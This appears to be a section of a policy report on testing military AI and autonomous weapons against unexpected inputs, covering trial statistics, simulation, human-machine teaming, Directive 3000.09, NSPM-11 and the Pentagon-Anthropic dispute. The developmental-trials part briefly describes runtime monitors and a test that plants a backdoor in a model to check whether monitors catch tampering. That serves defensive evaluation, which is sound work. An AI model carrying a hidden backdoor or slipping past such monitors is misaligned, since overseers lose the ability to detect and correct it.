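### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose the classifier gets 300 randomly chosen pictures right out of 300. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be:

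- 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A classifier that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials, so if it passes them all, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. They can't claim a much lower rate with the same confidence, because a classifier with a failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 300 trials about 22% of the time.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If a drone sends back 10,000 images, a true error rate of 1% means about 100 errors.

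The calculation also depends on two assumptions that are easy to break:

- **The trials sample the conditions of use.** If 270 of the pictures were clear and 30 foggy, the foggy ones support only a failure rate below about 10% in fog. If none showed snow, the test supports no limit at all for snow.
- **The trials are independent.** If the 300 pictures show only ten vehicles, 30 times each, the test may be worth little more than ten trials. Ten trials without a failure support a rate below about 26%.

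Unexpected inputs violate the first assumption almost by definition. Retraining is also a problem, because the 300 trials tested the old version. They are still useful evidence about the new version, but strictly, the count of trials starts again with each update.

### Ten factors with three levels each

To sample the conditions of use, testers first have to list them. Take ten factors, such as weather, light, ground, camera height and camouflage, and give each one three levels, such as clear, rain and fog. The number of combinations is:

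- 3¹⁰ = 59,049

At ten minutes per flight, testing each combination once would take about 410 days of non-stop flying. The Department of Defense estimates in the September guidebook that a real autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios.

Pairwise coverage reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of levels appears together at least once. With three factors of two levels each, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

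| Test | Weather | Light | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | desert |
| 2 | clear | night | snow |
| 3 | fog | day | snow |
| 4 | fog | night | desert |

Fog and clear weather each appear with day, night, snow and desert. The number of tests avoided by covering pairs rather than all combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three levels each have 405 pairs of levels, and each test covers 45 of them, so about 15 well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair.

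The four tests above never combine fog, night and snow, so a classifier that fails only when all three occur together will pass. With ten factors there are 3,240 possible sets of three levels, and 15 tests can cover at most 1,800 of them, or 56%. Testers can cover every set of three with several dozen tests, but those tests would still leave out most sets of four.

Pairwise coverage also gives no useful failure rate, because most pairs appear only once or twice. If the classifier fails 20% of the time in fog at night, one test under those conditions will miss the problem four times out of five. And the method covers only the factors and levels on the list, so a new kind of camouflage net that nobody thought to include won't appear in any of the 15 tests.

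Engineers adopted pairwise testing for ordinary software because one setting or a pair of settings triggers most faults there. This reasoning is weaker for a neural network, whose output depends on thousands of pixels at once. Pairwise testing is still a good way to choose a first set of flights, since it finds the simple failures with few tests.

### Simulation

A simulator can test far more combinations of conditions than real flights can. Some programs automatically vary the weather, lighting, sensor noise and positions of objects, which produces scenes that a human planner might never think of.

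In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends alternating between large batches of simulated tests and small numbers of realistic ones. Testers use the large batch to find the conditions where the machine's behaviour starts to change, then use their expensive test flights to examine those conditions. If the flight results differ from the simulation, the simulation is usually wrong, so testers correct it and run the batch again.

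The same guidebook advises against spending flights on conditions in which the machine is known to fail or to succeed easily. This saves money but fits poorly with the February warning about pockets of failure. A classifier that looks safe throughout a region in simulation may still fail somewhere in it, so a few flights at randomly chosen points would be a sensible check.

A huge number of simulated runs can also look more convincing than it should. A million simulated missions without a failure would support a failure rate below about 3 in a million, but only under the conditions the simulator models. If 2% of real missions involve something the simulator leaves out, the machine could fail on all of them, making its real failure rate 2%. Simulation can also be slow, because some autonomous systems' software runs properly only in real time. At that speed, one computer would need 19 years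 to run a million ten-minute missions.

### Developmental trials

On a closed range, testers control what the machine encounters but use real hardware, so the camera vibrates, the processor overheats and messages arrive late. They can park an unfamiliar vehicle on the range and follow the whole response, from the detector flagging the vehicle to the machine's fallback behavior and what appears on the operator's screen.

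For a system with a backup controller, the February guidebook says testers should verify that the monitor detects in real time when the model is unreliable. They should also verify that control switches to the backup and returns to the model in time, and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, testers should also check attention, fatigue and response time. The National Academies add a way to test whether monitors catch hidden tampering, in which testers build a backdoor into the model, trigger it and see whether the monitor detects it.

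The Department of Defense says that when a system has a validated runtime monitor, the rest of the system can be certified on weaker evidence. This is reasonable for dangers the monitor can calculate, but not for wrong target labels.

Testers also need to record what the machine perceived and why it acted, because it can act correctly for the wrong reason. The September guidebook describes a self-driving vehicle that might stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red. It would stop correctly at every stop sign on the test range. Records of what its vision software responded to could reveal the mistake before the vehicle stopped for a red lorry, although such records may be hard to interpret if the software is a neural network.

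### Why good parts can make a poor team

Suppose a test shows that a classifier misses 100 of 1,000 tanks. In a separate test with the same pictures, human analysts also miss 100. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same tank only about ten times:

- 1,000 × 10% × 10% = 10

But the machine and the analyst may both struggle with the same tanks, such as those under nets or in fog. In the worst case, both miss the same 100 tanks, and adding the analyst finds no more. Each scores 90% either way, so testers can distinguish these cases only by comparing the errors or testing the two together.

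People and machines also behave differently when they work together. An analyst who searches carefully alone may look less carefully once software has marked the likely tanks. An alarm that works well in a quiet laboratory may go off while the operator is on the radio. In the National Academies experiment, people adapted to the software agent's poor communication.

In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense groups the qualities of a human-machine team under three headings. The first is whether the people and the machine have accurate information and a compatible view of the situation. The second is how they pass responsibility to each other. The third is whether they have the resources to continue under stress, including enough attention for the most important task. The department admits that measures of the interaction are incomplete.

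### The human-systems framework

In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a framework for testing how people work with AI. It covers 13 concepts, which the Department of Defense summarises in the February guidebook. These seven bear most directly on unexpected inputs:

| Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Mental models | check whether users can predict what the system will do |
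| Boundary awareness | check whether users know the system's limits |
| Situation awareness | measure it with more than users' own reports |
| Trust and reliance | compare trust with the system's performance in different conditions |
| Workload | measure it in normal and abnormal conditions, within safety limits |
| Emergence | allow free play, and follow up any unplanned behaviour |
| Training quality | test representative users instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews |

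The last row matters because an engineer who helped build the classifier already knows that it struggles in snow, and will catch errors that a newly trained operator would accept. The office acknowledges that no ready-made measures exist for emergence or explanations.

### Measuring performance, workload and trust

A fair test of team performance compares people alone, the machine alone and the two together on similar scenarios, in a varied order so that practice doesn't favour one condition. The public DASH figures mostly leave out results for people and the machine working together.

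To measure workload, testers usually give operators a questionnaire after each run. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the Pentagon's operational testing, says surveys are often the only way to evaluate usability, workload, fatigue and frustration. This seems too pessimistic for workload, because testers can also time how quickly an operator answers a routine radio call, which usually takes longer when the operator is busy. To measure situation awareness, they can pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator where the drone is and what it will do next.

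Calibrated trust takes more than one number. In this invented test, two crews use the same classifier:

| Condition | Classifier is right | Crew A accepts | Crew B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| Fog | 50% | 95% | 52% |

Crew A relies on the classifier as much in fog as in clear weather, so its reliance is poorly calibrated. Crew B looks much better calibrated, but if it chooses at random which labels to accept in fog, about half of those it accepts will be wrong. Testers therefore need to record separately how often each crew accepts right labels and how often it accepts wrong ones.

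The right test also depends on the operator's role. If a person approves each action, the Department of Defense recommends focusing on whether the screen lets them make an informed decision. If the person only supervises, testers should check that the machine raises an alert and that the supervisor responds well to it. If no one supervises, they should check that the machine stays within the commander's intent by itself.

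### Recovery from planted failures

Testers have to create unexpected situations to see how a team copes with them. The September guidebook recommends test controls that can alter sensor readings, insert software faults or override the machine's decisions. Testers can then record how long the crew takes to notice the failure, whether it finds the cause, and how long it takes to regain control of the mission. They should also include runs without a fault, because otherwise a crew that distrusts everything could score well.

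These tests yield little data per crew. Once operators have seen one planted failure, they expect more, so their response to the first is the closest to how they would respond in real service. Suppose 9 of 12 crews notice their first planted failure. The detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. A sample this small can reveal a serious weakness in the screen or the training, but it can't show that a revised screen raises the detection rate by ten percentage points.

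It also matters which failure testers choose to plant. A frozen video picture is easy to plant and fairly easy to spot, but it is less like the problem crews will face than a confident wrong label on an unfamiliar vehicle, which is harder to plant and to spot.

### Looking for team failures at the design stage

Planted failures require a working system, or at least a good mock-up. In a proposal from December 2025, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, set out a way to look for team failures while the design is still on paper. The three work for the British company Synoptix. Their method has five steps:

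- Draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, and in what order.
- Mark every point at which one passes something to the other.
- Go through a general list of possible failures at each point.
- Rewrite each failure so that it fits the particular system.
- Trace its causes back through the diagram and its effects forward.

The general list consists mostly of questions. Does the output change a lot when the input changes slightly? Does the machine report how uncertain it is? Does performance fall gradually or suddenly near the edge of the operating envelope? Another question is whether the person uses the output as the designer intended.

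In the worked example, software advises air traffic controllers on the landing order at an invented airport. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the software recommends a new sequence that the controller can't understand in time. Larwood and colleagues trace the consequences and find that the controller may start to ignore the software altogether or may follow its advice without understanding it. They also trace the problem back to two possible causes, data near the edge of the operating envelope and a recommendation that keeps changing with small changes in the input. Designers could reduce these frequent changes by having the software keep its recommendation until the input has clearly changed.

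This kind of analysis is cheap, and moving a warning on a drawing costs far less than rebuilding a cockpit. But the proposal includes no trial, so nobody knows how many real failures the analysis would find. It also produces no failure rates, and analysts can list only the failures they imagine. Researchers could evaluate the method by giving the same design to several groups of analysts and comparing their lists with what later goes wrong in developmental trials.

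### Operational trials

In an operational trial, ordinary crews use the machine in an exercise or wargame against opponents who try to beat it. This stage is the most likely to produce an input that no tester planned. An opposing unit may hang washing over its vehicles, or a crew may use a drone for a job its designers never considered. The National Academies expect operational tests to expose environmental effects that lower performance, which developers can then correct with new training data.

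Such trials are too expensive to repeat often, and fifteen missions without a failure support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 18% per mission. DOT&E accepts that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible and relies on simulation to extend live operational testing, provided that testers keep checking the simulation against physical tests.

Some of the trials already described come close to this stage. Maven's first field trial measured correct identifications, DASH-3 measured valid plans and planning time, and the X-62A team recorded takeovers by safety pilots. All three gave useful results, but organisations involved in the programmes ran them, and the public accounts don't report how well people recovered from planted errors. A public report on an independent operational test would need to include the number of trials, the conditions, the crews' experience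 and the errors people caught or missed.

### Monitoring after fielding

Testing continues after units receive the system because conditions and the model both change. The February guidebook recommends releasing a system to a few users first and setting thresholds in advance for when to intervene. It also recommends that testers keep evaluating the operators, who often become less engaged as a machine takes over their work.

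How reliably a threshold detects a drop in accuracy depends on the sample size. Suppose analysts label 100 random images a week from a classifier that is normally 90% accurate. They should find about ten errors, give or take three. If accuracy falls to 80%, they will find about 20, which stands out. If it falls to 88%, they will find about 12, which could easily be chance. They would need to label about 2,000 images a week to detect the smaller drop as clearly.

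Users also find new uses for their equipment. According to the September guidebook, designers built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous machine has no operator to adapt it continuously, so the Department of Defense expects testers to do much of the work of proving a new use.

This problem is much greater with language models. Testers have to find out both how well a model does its intended task and which other tasks people can rely on it for. In February 2025, the Department of Defense described generative AI testing as in its infancy and left a fuller treatment to later editions. Logs of what people ask GenAI.mil would now be a good source of test questions, especially if somebody checks a random sample of the answers instead of waiting for complaints.

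### Fewer testers and faster tests

All of this testing requires staff. On 27 May 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the list of programmes under its oversight shrank from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per post rose from about two to nearly six. The department expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year.

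The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The June report found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff who assess individual programmes said they had been assigned more programmes, or ones outside their expertise. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They told GAO that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

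That warning comes mainly from interviews with the remaining staff, who have a stake in the matter but also know the work best. The audit didn't count weapons that had failed because of the cuts, and it was probably too early to. The staff also worried that the armed services could avoid some operational testing by using a faster route for buying prototypes and new equipment. In February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programmes and whether the department needs its own store of test data.

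The department argues that the old sequence of tests takes too long. DOT&E wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all of them, including early use in the field. Testers who join a programme early can find problems while they still cost little to fix. The approach also suits AI, because a year is too long to wait for the operational test of a classifier that changes every week.

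Faster testing may not need fewer testers. According to the February guidebook, test teams that might once have shrunk after a system entered service will have to stay in place, because the model and its surroundings keep changing. Combined tests also rely more on data from the contractor, who wants the system to pass. The independent office can correct for that only if it has enough experts to examine the data, and GAO found that it had too few.

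Outsiders have also had less to examine. DOT&E released its annual report in March 2026, but by the end of July none of its unclassified annual reports remained on its website.

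## Military policy and doctrine

A Department of Defense directive requires US weapons programmes to run realistic tests, however few testers the Pentagon employs, but the guidebooks on how to run those tests are only advice. When a machine has met something unexpected and done the wrong thing, this difference determines whether anyone broke a rule.

### Binding policy, doctrine and guidance

Binding policy, such as presidential memorandums and department directives, tells officials what they must do. The people who issue these documents can rewrite or waive them. A law is harder to change because that takes an act of Congress. Doctrine describes how forces should plan and fight. The US military calls it authoritative but expects commanders to use judgement in applying it, so they can depart from it for a good reason. Guidance recommends a way of doing something.

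Policy, doctrine and guidebooks differ in how binding they are. Suppose a drone attacks a bus that its classifier mislabelled as a tank. The programme broke binding policy if nobody tested the classifier under realistic conditions. If the staff skipped a check in their targeting doctrine, the commander would have to justify that. The testers did nothing wrong if they used a sound method other than the one in a guidebook.

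### Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop

The main binding text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and last reissued in January 2023. It contains the three categories of weapon described at the start. It doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or systems that aren't weapons. This excludes chatbots and planning tools, and probably also targeting software that only makes recommendations.

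The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. A US government paper from 2018 described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. The directive doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop", although many people believe it requires one, and a Defense Department official said so in a statement that appears in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

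The directive also sets out how a programme can get approval for a weapon that selects its own targets without further human input, which implies that such weapons are not banned. The official may have meant that in practice a person always decides to launch, but that person may have no say in what the weapon does later. For example, a commander might send a weapon to destroy radar vehicles in a certain valley within the next hour. The commander has exercised judgement, but if the weapon detects an unfamiliar vehicle under a net, nobody will see the image before the weapon attacks the vehicle or leaves it alone.

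### Limits on each engagement

The Pentagon directive's most direct rule for unexpected situations is that a weapon must complete its engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing, which in effect makes abstention or deferral compulsory.

This works well for limits a machine can measure. A clock shows when the hour is up, and the navigation system shows when the weapon has left the valley. A strange vehicle that appears in the valley after 40 minutes triggers neither limit. The weapon would have to stop only if its designers had added another limit, such as a threshold on a detector's score, and the directive doesn't require a detector.

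A weapon that has lost its radio link can't receive more input from its operator, so it has to end any engagement that it can't keep within limits. The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version has no separate rule on this, but its definitions have much the same effect, because a weapon that starts choosing targets when its link fails is an autonomous weapon and needs approval as one.

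The definitions partly settle the earlier case of the drone swarm whose target, a formation of tanks, had scattered. An operator can select a particular formation, but a model of tank is too general to count as a selected group. The drones are therefore autonomous weapons if they may attack any tank of that model, but semi-autonomous if they may attack only tanks from the original formation. Applying that limit is difficult because a picture of a lone tank under a tree doesn't show which formation it came from.

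### Testing and acceptable risk

Under the directive, testers must check that a weapon functions as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use, which amounts to watching for distribution shift.

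NOTUS reports that the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI. The directive sets no sample sizes or failure rates, though several of its requirements apply to AI by name. According to the Congressional Research Service, a system would have to be tested again if its operating state changed, for example through machine learning. A weapon that learned during a patrol would therefore be hard to field, and a model that stayed fixed between updates would need new tests after each one.

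The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It explicitly rejects minimizing risk by never attacking, which is sensible because a weapon that abstained from every target would be safe but useless. The acceptable level corresponds to the penalty for abstaining in the earlier decision rule, but the directive doesn't include a figure or a method for choosing one.

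The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear steps for switching functions on and off. The technology must also be explainable to "relevant personnel", who could be engineers rather than operators. A screen showing position, fuel and mode might meet these requirements without indicating that the last image was unfamiliar to the system.

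### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. A modified weapon goes through both again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Moving a weapon from desert to snow could require new reviews. Weekly retraining probably wouldn't, unless the new model behaved very differently, but the directive lets officials decide whether a change is large enough.

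Some weapons must be tested but are exempt from the senior review, the Pentagon's highest level of scrutiny. They include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised defensive systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a base, ship or vehicle. These defensive systems need to react quickly, but the exemption would probably also cover the Patriot battery that fired automatically on an American fighter in 2003, the best-known case of a defensive weapon misidentifying friendly aircraft.

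The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver removes the required approvals and the checks reviewers must make. The weapon must still be tested, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that it was. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of the U.S. Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

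DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore can't tell how long reviews take or whether one has ever stopped a weapon that handled unexpected inputs badly.

### NSPM-11 and conditions outside the envelope

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, so unlike the directive it also applies to chatbots and planning tools. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines two of these terms in ways that separate normal from unexpected conditions:

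- **Reliability:** performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions".
- **Robustness:** maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

The second definition goes further than the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive incorporates and which call for testing within a system's defined uses. A classifier intended for clear weather might be right 95% of the time in those conditions and 40% of the time in fog. It could be reliable under the memorandum, but whether it is robust depends on the required level of performance, which the memorandum doesn't specify.

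It also doesn't settle whether abstaining counts as performance. If the classifier recognised fog and withheld its labels, it would give no wrong answers but also find no tanks. NIST, the US standards agency, uses similar wording in its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, but adds that a robust system should minimise harm to people in unexpected settings. By that standard, a drone that abstains or returns home can be robust. This interpretation is probably the most workable, since nobody can promise normal accuracy in unlisted conditions. It suits a missile defence system less well, because doing nothing can be the most harmful response.

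The memorandum requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave the defence secretary, working through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods. The methods would be published only "where appropriate". The memorandum also orders a plan for an AI test range and a curriculum that teaches staff what AI systems can't do, both of which could help with unexpected inputs.

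Agencies must also prevent companies from materially modifying a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives crews some protection from unannounced updates, but only if the officials who approve a change also tell the crews.

### Has the directive changed?

President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December, no updated version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the update or what changed. The latest version available is from January 2023. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days.

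*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, which should begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces.

Before the deadline, experts disagreed about what the update should cover. CSIS argued in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs drones, as well as the drones themselves. This would close a gap in the current rules, which focus on the missile even though a wrong label from a planning system can do as much harm as one from a missile's seeker. Just Security preferred to update the existing definitions rather than overhaul them.

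### What doctrine tells commanders and operators

The directive requires the armed services to develop training and doctrine that explain what an autonomous weapon can and can't do, including when an enemy interferes. Commanders must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and operator training. A commander who used a drone in the Arctic that had been tested only in the desert might break that rule, although the directive doesn't define how closely operating conditions must match test conditions.

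Targeting doctrine gives more practical instructions, though most of it wasn't written with AI in mind. Under the US Army's manual *Army Targeting* (2023), staffs set standards that separate targets, which are reports accurate and recent enough for an attack, from suspected targets, which need confirmation first. A doubtful label from a drone fits naturally into the second group. But the standards deal mainly with the precision of the location and the age of the report, so if software confidently labels a bus as a tank and gives exact coordinates from a minute ago, the bus could pass as a target.

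The US Air Force's *Targeting* (2021) follows joint doctrine, which has two further checks. In vetting, analysts assess the intelligence behind a target. In validation, the staff check that attacking it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Vetting is the better defence against a doubtful output, provided that the analysts consult sources other than the data the software used. The wrong entry for the school at Minab shows that this is essential.

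None of these checks gives an operator a rule for acting on a confidence score of 70%. A unit could write its own rule, such as treating any detection by software alone as a suspected target until a person or a second type of sensor confirms it. Waiting for confirmation would be slow in a fast battle, but the rule wouldn't depend on the score being accurate.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff revised joint targeting doctrine in 2026. Bloomberg disclosed details of the changes from internal Pentagon documents, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that people initiate actions under the present rules, but that the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, because of the speed of future wars and rivals' progress. Both outlets are Russian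 and Sputnik is state-owned, so the emphasis may be theirs, though Sputnik also quotes a Joint Staff spokesperson confirming the revision.

### Britain, NATO and China

America's allies also avoid a fixed requirement for a human in the loop. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, collects several of the formulas:

| Source | Wording on the human role |
|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
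| Britain's JSP 936, 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO principles, 2021, revised 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Joint statement by 42 states at UN talks, 2025 | "meaningful human control" |

The word "appropriate" usefully lets commanders treat an incoming missile differently from a building, but it makes a breach hard to prove. "Meaningful" has a similar weakness. "Control" is stronger than "judgment" or "oversight" because it suggests that someone can still affect what the weapon does after launch. British policy combines the two approaches, as the wider framework around JSP 936 refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

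JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI, implements a 2022 policy that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The people who want to use a system must therefore prove that it meets this standard, which is a good starting point for handling unfamiliar inputs. NATO's principles are closer to the American ones of 2020. They call for well-defined uses, testing within those uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An operator has to notice the behaviour before switching the system off, so this safeguard helps more with obvious errors, such as a drone flying in circles, than with subtle ones, such as a plausible but wrong label.

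China defined unacceptable weapons more narrowly in a 2022 paper for the UN talks. The paper lists five features: lethality, no human involvement at any stage, no way to stop the weapon, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn by itself beyond human expectations. The last feature is unusual because it directly addresses machines that change in use. But if a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, an off switch is enough to make it acceptable, even if it can't tell a tank from a decoy.

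Chinese military writers have been more open about unreliable AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Many of the experts who wrote them doubted that China's forces had good enough data and testing, and worried about systems that users couldn't understand and enemies could attack. American testers describe largely the same problems. Journal articles don't bind Chinese commanders, though, so they are weak evidence of how a unit would handle a doubtful output.

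### Speed against assurance

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritized speed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CSIS argues that Russia, which has come closest to a fully autonomous drone with the V2U, learns from using it in Ukraine, and that American forces can't match that by deliberating. It therefore wants the US military to start experimenting in its own exercises, with systematic evaluation after each mission.

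Critics think the administration has gone too far. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only pays lip service to legal protections. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" into causing an incident that cost the United States its access to allied bases.

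The two sides disagree less about unexpected inputs than they seem to. A slow process leaves an old model in use after the enemy has changed its camouflage, and the directive itself requires that developers be able to reprogram weapons quickly. The experiments that CSIS proposes for exercises are also a form of testing. The risk of moving faster depends on which steps the Pentagon drops. Cutting a month of waiting for signatures may lose little if the reviewers would have found nothing, but if the Pentagon skips the flights in snow, no one will know how the weapon behaves there until a unit uses it.

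Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about a revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Armed forces have a strong reason to want weapons that work, but that reason is weaker when a failure harms strangers rather than their own troops, or when nobody notices it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

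The same argument became a contract dispute in early 2026. Hegseth had ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to remove contract terms that barred fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with measures that included labelling the company a supply chain risk. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls these measures unprecedented coercive actions.

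Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the best current models weren't reliable enough to run them, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be needed. The Pentagon held that the government and its commanders decide how to use lawful tools, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. NSPM-11 later made this policy. Under it, no company may be able to block or disable an AI system that troops rely on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to temporary exceptions.

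Public evidence on reliability supports Anthropic's caution. In tests, models from several companies have given false answers when they could have declined to answer, and have given different advice on nuclear weapons in response to identical prompts. Those tests didn't put a model in charge of a weapon, so they don't measure how often one would attack the wrong target, but a buyer would need to see much better results before trusting a model to control a weapon.

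The Pentagon has the stronger case on who should decide. A supplier shouldn't be able to withdraw software from a unit in the middle of an operation because it dislikes the mission, and Congress and the courts are better placed than a company to set limits on the use of force. But "lawful" is a weak standard for reliability, because the law of war requires care in choosing targets but doesn't set a maximum error rate for a classifier. The directive's testing and review rules do more to ensure reliability, but the Pentagon can rewrite or waive them by itself, whereas it needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

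### Congress and the United Nations

Congress could make such rules harder to drop by putting them into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would do this for the review process and for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Liang, autonomous weapons would also need:

- a way for operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack
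- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The records would help an investigator work out why, for example, a drone attacked a bus. Manual control is less useful for a munition seconds from impact or a drone that has lost its link to its operator. A proposed database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses may be the most valuable measure for unexpected inputs, because testers have few real examples to learn from and near misses are much more common than disasters. The bill would also give the operational test office more responsibility, although this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

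The House version requires less. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate version doesn't directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the current waiver would survive. Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October. It had not passed the bill by early December.

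An earlier law, the defence act for 2026, does more for language models and other software outside the directive. It requires the Pentagon to create a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and use it on all major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. GenAI.mil qualifies, but a specialised targeting tool with 200 users might not, even though its mistakes could matter far more.

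International rules will take longer. On 21 November 2026, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The experts will have to choose between terms such as "judgment" and "control", and decide whether a commander who approves an attack in advance still exercises enough judgment or control when the weapon meets something nobody foresaw.
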